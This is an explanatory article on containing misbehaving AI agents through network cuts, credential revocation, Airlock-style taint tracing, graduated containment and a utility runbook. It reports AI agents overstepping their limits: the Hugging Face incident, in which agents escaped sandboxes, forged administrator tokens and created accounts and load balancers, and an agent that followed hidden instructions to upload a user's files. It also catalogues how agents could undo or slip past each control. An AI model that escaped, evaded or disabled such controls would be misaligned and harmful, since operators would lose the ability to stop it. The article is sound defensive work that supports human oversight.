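When each switch severs a different group of links, choosing switches becomes NP-hard too. An AI might have a hundred separate routes, with each switch severing some of them. Finding the least disruptive set of switches that together sever all hundred is a well-known hard problem called set cover. The theorem also stops applying, so the operators may not find a flow that proves their cut is the least disruptive. Telecommunications engineers face the same difficulty with cables that share a duct, since one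 digger can sever them all. Coudert, Pérennes and colleagues (2016) report in *Combinatorial optimization in networks with Shared Risk Link Groups* that minimum cuts in such networks are NP-hard to compute and hard to approximate.

Choosing which groups of links to cut isn't necessarily easier on a simple network. *Minimum Label k-Cut on Planar Graphs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) studies the related problem of finding the fewest groups of links whose removal breaks a network into a required number of pieces. As that number grows, the problem stays hard even on networks where no link belongs to more than one loop and no group has more than two links. It becomes easy on the same networks if the links in each group form a single path or loop.

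These hardness results matter less for a small company, because a computer can check all 128 options at the water utility instantly. General optimisation software often solves much larger cases too. Hardness matters more when many agents are running and the operators need an answer within a second.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for supervising agents while they run, which uses four graduated levels of containment instead of choosing links by optimisation. Levels are easier to explain to staff than a calculation, but an operator who has chosen a level for the agent may still have to decide which of the store's links to cut.

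### Airlock: cutting links while agents keep working

Unlike the utility's map, a group of working agents changes during the calculation, as new tasks start and messages arrive. By the time anyone raises an alarm, other agents may have read the faulty output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a system that computes a minimum cut under these conditions.

Airlock runs on top of EdgeCitadel, which controls what agents can do and was written by some of the same researchers. Every machine, or *site*, has a supervising program that handles all messages between agents, reads of shared data and outside actions. Agents never hold the passwords for devices. An agent that starts another agent can pass on only permissions it has. The supervising program can pause a task, hold back its outside actions or hold a single message, and can later undo any of these. It can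 also permanently revoke a permission or credential.

When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces who has read it. The supervising programs log every read, and from these logs a central controller builds a graph of which work used which data. A piece of work counts as *tainted* if it is the original fault or if it used something that was already tainted at the time. In symbols, work v that used the output of work u is tainted if

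u is tainted, and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u, v)

where the two times are when u became tainted and when v used its output. An agent that read a document before the fault entered it therefore stays clean.

The rule can mark too much because Airlock treats all of an agent's inputs as used unless the agent declares which ones it used. In a small trial, three coding agents revised a document together while a faulty copy of their file store supplied an outdated version three times. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared message board as tainted, although old text that an agent sees may not affect what it writes.

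Airlock can contain the tainted work in two ways. By default, it uses *full quarantine*, which pauses everything the faulty output has reached and revokes its access to the outside. It can instead use an *optimised cut*. The controller maps only the work in progress and the actions each piece could take next, since it can't undo finished actions. It then looks for the least disruptive set of switches that separates the tainted work from the protected effects.

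In this calculation every action has a deadline, the earliest moment at which it could take effect. Airlock counts a switch as severing a link only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the time now, β is an allowance of 50 milliseconds for planning, L is the expected delay in reaching the site (400 milliseconds by default) and d is the deadline. A hold on a lamp command due in 300 milliseconds therefore counts for nothing, and the controller has to stop the command in some faster way or accept that it will go through. The same hold on a command due in five seconds counts in full.

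Airlock mostly avoids the problem of grouped switches because its switches are nested. Pausing a task stops everything that leaves it, holding its outside actions stops part of that, and revoking one permission stops an even smaller part. Zhan and colleagues prove that with nested switches the problem reduces to an ordinary minimum cut, which their program solves in about 0.03 milliseconds. A credential shared by several running tasks breaks the nesting. If there are up to 12 such exceptions, the program tries every combination, which can mean 2¹² = 4,096 calculations. If there are more, it uses general optimisation software.

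The delay estimates can be badly wrong. The slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or longer, against the expected 0.4. Each site also keeps its own log, so the controller may not yet have heard about a message that is already on its way. Airlock therefore starts with a broad hold and narrows it after confirmation, a procedure the paper calls *fence-then-prune*:

1. At the alert, the controller applies its first cut and orders the sites to hold any new output from systems on the tainted side. If a deadline is close, it also holds everything that leaves the tainted work.
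2. The controller waits until each site confirms that the holds are in force, and reads each site's log up to the moment of confirmation. It then checks that the holds separate all the tainted work, including any it has just discovered, from the protected effects.
3. It recomputes the minimum cut and releases the holds that this cut doesn't need. Before each release, it checks that the remaining holds still separate the two sides.

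If a site doesn't answer, the controller releases nothing. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted action can reach a protected effect once step 2 is complete. The proof doesn't cover actions that take effect between the alert and the end of step 2. When they ran a simplified model of the procedure without the order to hold new output, tainted actions escaped after confirmation in 31 of 400 runs.

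The water utility could follow the same procedure manually. Operators would first hold everything leaving the agent and the store, including the data billing staff read. After confirming the holds and checking the logs, they would reconnect billing and keep the four links in the minimum cut severed. The broad hold would do little harm because billing staff can wait an hour.

### Airlock against simpler controls

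Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the stop controls of two widely used tools: A2A, Google's protocol for agents that give each other tasks, and LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a graph of steps. Seven agents at three sites worked through fixed plans containing a fault the researchers had inserted. The agents were ordinary programs that followed a script, so every control was tested on the same messages and the same fault. A run was *clean* if no action based on the faulty output reached a protected effect after the alert. The researchers also measured how much of the healthy work put at risk by the fault or the response was finished without having to be redone.

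| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the flagged agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

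Cancelling the flagged agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output and sent the harmful commands themselves. Returning to a LangGraph checkpoint eventually finished all the healthy work, but it repeated 25 outside actions. Repeating a payment would do harm, unlike repeating a lamp command.

On matched runs, the optimised cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than quarantine on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The gap between 83% and 100% is therefore weaker evidence for the cut than it looks. Quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages, and the researchers recommend it as the default.

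The optimised cut did much better than quarantine when the fault spread heavily, with every tainted task also taking actions outside its plan and starting further tasks. Both methods were clean in all ten runs, but quarantine kept a median of 54% of the healthy work, compared with 100% for the cut. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0019), though all ten runs used variations of one workflow.

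A second comparison tested different strategies on EdgeCitadel itself. One was based on G-Safeguard, an earlier method that looks for suspicious agents in a group and cuts their future outgoing links. This strategy was clean in 12 of 54 runs, compared with 3 for filtering the faulty agent's output and 15 for stopping its whole team. These methods have the same weakness as the water utility cut that fails once the store holds bad data. Every strategy received the same alert, so the comparison doesn't test how well G-Safeguard detects a faulty agent.

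Both Airlock methods were clean in all 54 runs, and so were three alternatives. Stopping every task that the plan placed after the faulty agent kept only 38% of the healthy work. A stripped-down version of Airlock that traced and held the tainted data, without pausing any agents, kept 94%. A version that picked switches greedily, taking the best value first, kept 100%. Tracing seems to explain most of Airlock's success in these runs, and the results give little reason to prefer an exact minimum cut to a greedy one. A tainted branch in these small workflows often had only one or two places to cut, so the two methods might perform differently in larger workflows.

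Deadlines also made a small difference. When the researchers delayed every control command by four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let through one harmful action in 12 runs, and the normal version let through none.

The researchers also tested Airlock with language models in a building with real lamps. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and the researchers corrupted one booking. The model that read the booking accepted it in every run with a fault. Without containment, Google's Gemma 4 and three commercial models carried out 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements over 20 runs. With either Airlock method, no wrong action followed the alert. When the fault started with the agent that planned for the whole building, quarantine also stopped the assistant that answered questions about the schedule. The optimised cut left the assistant running, and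 it answered five of six questions correctly in each run.

An assistant that keeps running isn't always useful. In another test, a household assistant had read a faulty device schedule into its memory before the alert. The optimised cut revoked its control of a lamp but let it keep talking to users. None of its later answers was correct, and it gave about 33 tainted ones per run. The cut followed the researchers' settings, which listed lamp commands as protected effects and answers as unprotected. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule kept all 45 answers correct, while the optimised cut averaged nine correct answers because Airlock counted tainted answers as work worth keeping. When the researchers gave those answers no value in a simulation, the optimised cut blocked the schedule in all 120 runs. Early in an incident, operators may do better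 with the simple block.

### Conditions that Airlock depends on

In most of the tests, an alert identified the true source of the fault. But operators may see only a symptom, such as one wrong command, and the source could be several agents back. In a smaller set of runs, Airlock received only the symptom and began containment there. The optimised cut was clean in 9 of 12 runs. It failed in all three runs of a workflow where the original fault had also fed other branches.

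Airlock also has trouble with larger networks. In tests with 63 agents across 16, 32 or 63 sites, only one of the 22 runs was clean, and none of the six at 63 sites was. The controller still chose its cuts quickly, but a single program had to read the logs from every site. At 63 sites that program fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, so harmful actions took effect before it had processed the log entries for the reads that led to them. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained a fault, and it released no holds early. The researchers suggest dividing the log reading among several programs, but they have not yet tested this.

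The guarantee also requires every outside action to pass through an EdgeCitadel gateway, so a forgotten login to a manufacturer's website would defeat Airlock just as it would defeat the utility's hand-drawn map. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the agents don't adapt to evade the controls. They designed Airlock to handle outdated data, corrupted outputs, injected instructions and agents that overstep their tasks. The proof doesn't cover an agent that looks for a way around the gateway, as agents in the Hugging Face incident did with their restrictions.

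## Deciding when to cut and how far to go

Airlock treats every alert as true and starts containment immediately. Most operators first have to decide whether to believe an alert, and then whether to do nothing, make a selective cut or stop everything. The AI may cause serious harm if they do nothing about a real alert, while stopping everything over a false one disrupts services for no benefit.

### Comparing expected losses

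Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, meaning that the AI will cause serious harm unless somebody intervenes. The figures below are illustrative and in thousands of dollars. The harm would cost 1,000. A selective cut costs 30 in lost service. If the alarm is real, a selective cut still leaves a 10% chance of the harm, because the operators may have missed a path. A full stop costs 90 and leaves no chance of harm.

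The *expected loss* of each option is its certain cost plus the cost of the harm multiplied by the chance of harm:

- do nothing: 1,000p
- selective cut: 30 + 0.1 × 1,000p = 30 + 100p
- full stop: 90

The first two are equal when p = 30/900, or about 3.3%. The last two are equal when p = 60/100, or 60%. So the operators should do nothing below 3.3%, stop everything above 60%, and make the selective cut in between. If the harm would cost 10,000, the thresholds fall to about 0.3% and 6%.

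| Cost of the harm | Chance the alarm is real | Do nothing | Selective cut | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | **10** | 31 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | **40** | 90 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 100 | **90** |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | **40** | 90 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 130 | **90** |

Severe harm favours wide cuts even on weak evidence, because a selective cut still leaves a 10% chance of the harm if the alarm is real. A full stop removes that chance but loses 60 more than the selective cut. If the harm is 1,000, removing the chance saves at most 100, so the full stop is better only when p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above 60%. If the harm is 10,000, it saves up to 1,000, and the full stop is better once p is above 6%.

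Write C_s and C_f for the costs of the selective cut and the full stop, H for the cost of the harm, and r for the chance that a real alarm still ends in harm after a selective cut. Then

the selective cut beats doing nothing if p > C_s / ((1 − r)H)

the full stop beats the selective cut if p > (C_f − C_s) / (rH)

Operators will usually know least about r. If r were 25% instead of 10%, which was the failure rate of Airlock's optimised cut when it started from a symptom, the threshold for a full stop in the first example would fall from 60% to 24%. If r were above two-thirds, the selective cut would never be the best option with these costs.

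Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3% chance from a 3% chance during an incident. The rule is more useful beforehand, when operators can work out which cut each kind of alarm would justify on each system.

### When the full stop endangers lives

Suppose a full stop at the water utility could leave the hospital without water, so the operators put its cost at 2,000 instead of 90. If the AI would do 10,000 in harm and the alarm is certainly real, the selective cut has an expected loss of 30 + 1,000 = 1,030, which is still below 2,000. The full stop is therefore the worse choice at any p unless the harm would exceed 19,700.

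The harm from a full stop also depends on how long it lasts. If the utility's tank holds six hours of water, stopping for an hour while staff look for a narrower cut may do little damage, but an eight-hour stop could be dangerous unless staff can run the pumps by hand. Operators also have to count recovery time, as in the Amazon outage.

If the AI could also endanger lives, giving the pump link an infinite price, as in the minimum-cut calculation, doesn't settle whether to cut it. An AI that can drain the tank threatens the same patients as a cut that stops the pumps. The operators then have to compare the chance of deaths if they cut the link with the chance if they leave it connected, whether or not they put a dollar value on those deaths.

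### What NIST advises operators to weigh

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on responding to security incidents under the number SP 800-61. Its 2012 edition, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, has the more concrete advice on containment. In it, NIST lists six criteria for choosing a strategy:

- how much damage or theft could occur
- whether staff need to preserve evidence
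- how the strategy affects the availability of services
- how much time and effort it takes
- how effective it is, including whether it contains the incident fully or only partly
- how long it will stay in place, from a four-hour workaround to a permanent fix

Three of these criteria correspond to terms in the expected-loss rule. Damage is H, lost availability makes up most of C_s and C_f, and partial effectiveness is r. NIST did not weight the criteria, so a hospital and an online shop could use the same list and reach different decisions.

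NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Revision 3, 2025) replaced the 2012 edition and doesn't repeat its list. NIST explains that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static document. The new edition still recommends setting criteria in advance and considering how long a containment measure will last. Possible factors include how critical the affected systems are, how the incident affects their functions and how easily they can recover. Service availability therefore still matters, but an operator who wants a checklist for choosing a cut has to write one or use the 2012 list.

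### Waiting to learn more

Operators can have good reasons to wait before cutting access. While they wait, they may learn which accounts and routes the AI is using, which would help them make a better cut, and they may want to collect evidence of what went wrong. A cut can also trigger further damage. The 2012 guide describes a malicious program that contacts another machine at regular intervals. When staff disconnect the program's host, the contact fails, and the program may then overwrite or encrypt the hard drive.

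Preserving evidence rarely requires a long wait. The 2012 guide recommends taking a snapshot of a system as soon as anyone suspects an incident, and operators can do that just before the cut. The risk that the program will react to the cut doesn't justify waiting by itself either, since the program would react the same way to a later cut. Waiting reduces that risk only if operators use the time to find and disable whatever triggers the reaction.

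The value of learning more is easier to calculate. Suppose the harm would be a loss of 1,000 and p is 50%, so the selective cut has the lowest expected loss, at 80. Suppose ten minutes with the logs would also show for certain whether the alarm is real. The operators would then stop everything and lose 90 if it is real, or do nothing and lose nothing if it is false. Their expected loss would be 45, which is 35 less than if they cut immediately.

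But a misbehaving AI could do the harm during those ten minutes. If q is the chance that it does so when the alarm is real, waiting adds 0.5 × 1,000q = 500q to the expected loss, so waiting is worthwhile only if q is below 7%. An agent can send many commands in the time a person takes to read one log, so q may well be higher.

Both editions of the NIST guidance warn that an attacker can break into more systems during a deliberate delay. The 2012 edition adds that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly leaves a machine compromised and the attacker uses it against others. CyberScoop reported that in the Hugging Face incident, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June 2026 but the run continued. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

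### How often an alarm is real

The value of p depends on how well the detector works and how rare dangerous actions are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for one detector, a classifier that checks the riskier actions of the company's programming agent before they run. Its first stage, a fast filter, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Its second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flagged, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

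If b is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this formula to Anthropic's rates. The values of b are illustrative.

| Dangerous actions | p after the fast filter | p after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
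| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

With the harm at 1,000, an alarm from both stages would justify a full stop in the first row, a selective cut in the second and no cut in the third, even though the detector is equally accurate in all three. Operators can't tell which row applies from a low false-alarm rate alone, so they also need a record of how many past alarms were real.

The figures for p are rough because Anthropic measured misses on only 52 dangerous actions and false alarms on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary ones. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't account for the 17% of dangerous actions that raise no alarm.

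### Automatic cuts and human approval

Security teams already automate some cuts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), written with partner agencies, covers software that responds to suspicious activity by following a prepared plan. The software can quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a credential, and it can match the speed of an automated attack. But if staff configure it badly, it may treat normal behaviour as an incident, isolate a healthy system and disrupt services. The agencies consider automated response usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team or an established system for analysing logs.

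A person can catch some of these mistakes, but people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

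Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The classifier also did much worse in a stress test with an older model, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. In that test, auto mode blocked only 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, and it also blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

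The experiment also gave testers a stream of routine requests, whereas an operator might be asked to approve cutting off an AI only a few times a year. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of single actions, perhaps because people look harder at larger and less frequent decisions. But users may also reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

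Operators can reasonably automate cuts that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and ask a person before making more disruptive ones. Suppose an automatic pause causes 1 unit of disruption instead of 30 and stops harm as well as the selective cut while it lasts. The threshold for using it is then 1/900, or about 0.1%, so operators can tolerate many false alarms. During the pause, a person can investigate before deciding whether to do anything more disruptive.

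Two AI companies already use versions of this. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way to continue, so a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software passes the decision to a person. OpenAI describes a monitor that tracks an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

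Operators also have to decide what happens when nobody responds to a pause. Claude Code ends the session if it reaches the limit while running without a user. That would be a poor default for an unattended pump controller, which should switch to a fallback mode before the tank runs low. NIST suggests automating some containment, but also recommends that staff always be able to choose and carry out containment measures manually.

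### Alarms that an attacker sets off

An attacker who can't break into the water utility's pumps might still be able to stop them by making the agent look dangerous. The attacker could plant text that leads the agent to attempt a forbidden command, or use a stolen credential to impersonate it. If the utility's software responds with a full stop, it shuts down the pumps, as the attacker intended. A misbehaving AI could use the same method against another agent that supervises it.

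An attacker can trigger a false alarm more easily when the potential harm is severe, because the threshold for a wide cut is lower. At a 60% threshold, the attacker has to produce convincing evidence, but at 6% a few odd log entries may be enough. Repeated false alarms can also lead staff to ignore or disable the automatic cut, which may be the attacker's goal.

Before a wide automatic cut, operators can require two independent signals, such as an alert about the agent's behaviour and an abnormal reading from the pumps. If each signal has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only 0.01% of the time. Requiring both also means missing more real incidents. If each detector independently misses 10% of them, at least one will miss 19%, so it makes sense to let one signal trigger a pause that causes little disruption and require two for a full stop.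 Operators can also limit how many automatic cuts the software makes in an hour, so that an attacker can't use it to disconnect one system after another.

### Graduated containment

The choice doesn't have to be final. In MI9, the framework for supervising agents mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues propose four levels of containment:

1. *Monitoring.* The agent keeps working, but the software collects more information and asks a person to approve high-risk decisions.
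2. *Planning intervention.* The agent can finish its current task but can't start new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. *Tool restriction.* The agent loses certain tools or gets safer versions, such as read access to a database without write access.
4. *Execution isolation.* The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

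Termination is a last resort. Stopping a trading agent mid-task could leave a bank exposed to losses that the agent was about to hedge, and blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a trading desk. The severity of the response depends on the violation and on how much autonomy the agent has. In one example for an investment bank, a trading agent that departs from its usual strategy is monitored more closely. If it trades something it isn't permitted to trade, it loses access to tools, and if its position exceeds 150% of its limit, the software isolates it.

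No published test of MI9 has shown that these levels work on live agents. Wang and colleagues evaluated the framework on 1,033 scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs of how MI9 and two alternatives would respond, and calculated the scores. In these logs, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked 57.8% of attempts, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for the alternatives. The evaluation didn't measure how much useful work the levels preserved or compare them with immediate shutdown. Wang and colleagues call for tests in live systems and tests in which an adversary attacks the controls, which would include setting them off on purpose.

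MI9 also doesn't specify how fast to move through the levels. Starting with the mildest one limits disruption, but each step gives the agent more time to act. Airlock instead starts with a broad hold and then narrows it, and Zhan and colleagues did test it on running agents. The better starting point depends on how severe the harm could be and how soon it could occur. If the water utility's agent produces odd demand forecasts, closer monitoring may be enough for the first hour. If it has already sent a dangerous pump command, the operators should begin with the broad hold.

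## Carrying out the cut in the right order

The water utility's operators could place that broad hold in the agent's harness, on its machine, or on the network between the machine and the pumps. The location affects how fast the hold works, who else loses service, and whether the AI can remove it.

### Eight places to cut

A *host firewall* is software on a machine that allows or blocks that machine's connections. A *network segment* is a group of machines behind a controlled entrance. *Routing* is how network equipment chooses where to send traffic, and operators can set the equipment to discard all traffic to or from certain addresses. The speeds below are rough estimates for staff who already have the access they need.

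| Where to cut | Speed | Precision | What else it disrupts | Could the AI undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permission in the harness | Seconds | One tool for one agent | Only tasks that need the tool | Yes, if it can edit the harness's settings |
| Credential | Seconds, but existing logins may work for an hour or more | One account | Every program that shares the account | Yes, if it can create an account or find another login |
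| Host firewall | Seconds | One program on one machine | Little, or the whole machine if the rule is broad | Yes, if it has administrator rights on the machine |
| Network segment | Seconds, if the segment already exists | One group of machines | Everything else in the group | Only with an account that controls the network |
| Outbound proxy | Seconds | One destination or type of request | Other programs that need the same destination | Only if it can change the proxy's settings or exploit a flaw in it |
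| Name lookup | Minutes to hours | One name | Everyone who uses the name | Yes, by using the numerical address |
| Routing | Seconds to minutes | A range of addresses | Every machine in the range | Only with an account that controls the routers |
| Physical cable | Minutes, or hours if nobody is on site | One cable | Everything that uses the cable, often including the management path | Not without a person's help |

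Blocking name lookup is the weakest way to cut off access. Computers store the answers to earlier lookups, so the agent's machine may keep using them, and a program that already knows a numerical address doesn't need a lookup.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the last column matters. According to OpenAI, an agent took full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) around its sandbox on 9 July 2026. It could then have changed any firewall rule on that machine. When it tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the connection. The agent got out anyway by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's internal network that agents could use without internet access of their own.

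Cutting access at the network level can also fail. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud accounts and used them to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to machines. The load balancers may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A network rule is therefore out of an agent's reach only if the agent can't obtain an account that can change the network.

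Operators can combine a precise cut close to the agent with a coarser one farther away. At the utility, they could remove the agent's permission to send pump commands and also block its network segment from reaching the gateway, so that the block remains in place if the agent restores its permission.

### Open connections and live tokens

Operators also need to block traffic and revoke credentials together, because each measure leaves a gap that the other can close. Many firewalls keep a list of open connections and apply their rules only when a new connection starts. A connection the agent opened earlier can therefore keep working after a new rule is added, until it closes or somebody clears it from the list.

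Revoking a credential can also take time to work. When a program logs in, it often receives a *token*, a temporary credential with an expiry time and a digital signature. Many services check only the signature and expiry time, not whether the account still exists, so the token and any copy of it on another machine keep working until the token expires.

Suppose the utility's agent logs in to the pump gateway at 13:50 and gets a 60-minute token. It gives a copy to a sub-agent on another machine. At 14:00 the operators respond to an alarm, and at 14:05 they clear the open connections of any machine they have blocked. The gateway checks the token with every command. The table shows which of the two agents can still command the pumps.

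| Time | Firewall rule on the agent's machine only | Account disabled only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent and sub-agent | Agent and sub-agent | Agent and sub-agent |
| 14:05 | Sub-agent | Agent and sub-agent | Sub-agent |
| 14:50 | Sub-agent, with a new token | Neither | Neither |

Even with both measures, the sub-agent has 50 minutes, enough to send 1,500 commands if it sends one every two seconds. The operators can prevent this by having the gateway reject the token itself, or by holding all automatic commands at the gateway until they have found every copy.

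Shorter tokens also help. If an alarm is equally likely at any point in a token's life, a 60-minute token has an average of 30 minutes left, and a five-minute token has two and a half. But programs then have to renew their tokens 12 times as often, and a failure of the login service would lock all of them out within five minutes.

Operators can't wait for every token to expire. During the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained Artifactory tokens that lasted a year. Agents running on another model later found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to make a new administrator token. If an AI can make new tokens, cancelling them one at a time achieves little, and operators have to replace the signing key. Every healthy program that relies on that key must then log in again.

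*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST, 2020) describes a design that deals with connections that are already open. *Zero trust* means that being on the company's network is not enough to give a machine access. A gatekeeper in front of each resource opens, monitors and closes connections on instructions from a separate decision service. If the decision service withdraws approval, the gatekeeper shuts down the live connection. Approval covers one session with one resource, so a login to the data store gives no access to the pumps. The instructions travel separately from ordinary data, which makes it easier to keep control of the gatekeepers while cutting the AI's traffic.

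NIST calls these principles an ideal that organisations may not be able to follow in full. At the utility, the gateway could control access to the pumps, but many older controllers can't check a login.

### Why segments have to exist beforehand

In a traditional network, all the servers in a data centre may share one segment, so a compromised machine can try to connect to any of them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends much smaller segments in which each server can reach only the systems it needs. Access rules can depend on the user, the device and the kind of connection as well as the network address.

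If the utility gave its agent its own network segment with three permitted links, staff could cut any link by switching off one rule. Separate rules for the data store would let them stop the store from sending schedules to the gateway while billing continued. The four-link minimum cut would then take four changes, which staff could prepare and test in advance.

An organisation can enforce such rules in several places. According to CISA, network devices such as routers can protect older equipment, but they may show little about which program or user is sending the traffic. Software on each machine can show more, and it keeps working when a laptop leaves the office, but someone has to install and maintain it, and it may not run on operational technology. Cloud and virtual machine platforms have their own controls, which may not transfer to another supplier. The utility would probably need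 software on its office servers and a firewall in front of its pump controllers.

CISA divides the work into four phases: choosing what to segment, finding everything it depends on, deciding on the rules, and testing and deploying them. An organisation can first run new rules in a *permissive mode*, which reports traffic that breaks the rules but doesn't block it. The reports reveal forgotten dependencies. CISA also suggests planning how to restore the old rules if the new ones cause trouble.

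Operators can't go through these phases in the middle of an incident. If they write a rule in ten minutes and switch it on, they find out which systems depend on the blocked traffic only when those systems stop working. The type of firewall also matters. NIST warns that basic firewalls, which treat each piece of traffic separately, are a very poor choice for small segments because staff can't adapt them quickly.

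Small segments take more effort to maintain, and CISA accepts that larger ones are easier to manage if the organisation adds monitoring. The utility could reasonably give its agent a small segment and leave ordinary office programs in a larger one.

A network segment does not protect against a service that its own rules permit. OpenAI's test agents, for example, got out through Artifactory, which the company's rules permitted. NIST compares the area behind a gatekeeper to the departure area of an airport, where everyone has passed security and can mix freely.

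### Boundaries that AI developers build

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different boundary for each of three products. The chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, the programming agent, works on the user's computer in a sandbox that denies network access by default. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

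Cowork's virtual machine contains only the agent's settings and the folders the user has shared. The user's passwords stay outside, and the machine receives a token with limited rights for one session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login. Two of the six barriers around the agent sit outside the machine's operating system, so they should hold even if the agent gains administrator rights inside it.

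At first, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, and any fault at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the harness out so that the agent could still answer the user and help find the fault. It also moved out the programs that connect the agent to local tools. Cutting off the virtual machine alone therefore doesn't isolate Cowork.

Anthropic also reports a failure that shows why traffic rules need to account for credentials. Cowork's outbound proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. A new proxy checks this traffic and passes only requests that carry the virtual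 machine's own token.

Anthropic had built the proxy that failed itself. The established tools around it, such as the software that runs the virtual machines, held up. A utility that writes its own software for blocking an agent should expect similar flaws.

The virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies install to watch their computers. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. Operators who need those logs should arrange to collect them before isolating anything.

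OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident allows its research machines to connect only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a controlled service that supplies cached content. The code for this work must run in virtual machines with two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of machines. Further controls should prevent a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own limits or opening a new route out.

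OpenAI is also developing tools to halt all evaluations that share a task or a type of agent, so that responders don't have to find each one. The plan addresses the routes that the agents used in July, but OpenAI says some of the changes are still under way and gives no results from testing the new boundaries.

The chip maker NVIDIA offers a hardware version of a control that an agent can't reach. Its Sentry software runs on BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's networking and is isolated from the server's own software. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can monitor agents from there and quarantine one within milliseconds, but its product page offers no test results. If Sentry works as claimed, even an agent with administrator rights on the server couldn't lift the quarantine. But the quarantine wouldn't stop a sub-agent that was using a copied token on a server without the hardware.

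### A runbook for the utility

A *runbook* is a list of steps that staff write in advance and follow during an incident. The utility's could look like this:

1. *Secure the management path.* Log in over a connection that doesn't depend on anything in the planned cut, and keep the session open. Check that none of the agent's accounts can use that connection.
2. *Hold the protected effects.* Set the gateway to accept commands only from the control room, and stop the update service from making internet requests. This works whichever route or token the agent uses, so it gives staff time for the other steps.
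3. *Block egress.* Block traffic out of the agent's segment at a point the agent can't control, then clear its open connections.
4. *Revoke credentials.* Disable the agent's accounts, reject its live tokens and replace any signing key it may have seen. Look for accounts the agent has created as well. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.
5. *Pause queued and delegated tasks.* A schedule waiting in the data store, a timed job or a request to another agent may run under a different account, so it can survive the earlier steps.
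6. *Preserve logs and memory.* Copy the contents of the machine's working memory before anyone restarts it, and save the logs before newer entries overwrite them.
7. *Notify the owners of dependent systems.* Tell them what is off, what still works and when to expect news, and ask them not to restart or reconnect anything.

This is the order for one person working alone. A larger team can do several steps at once, and a snapshot that takes only seconds can come before the cut. If the control room staff will have to run the pumps by hand, they need a call before step 2. Once the utility confirms that the cut is complete, it can narrow the hold, as Airlock does.

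### What goes wrong in another order

If staff block traffic before they secure the management path, they may lock themselves out, as Facebook's engineers did. The agent's open connection to the gateway might survive the block, and nobody could log in to close it.

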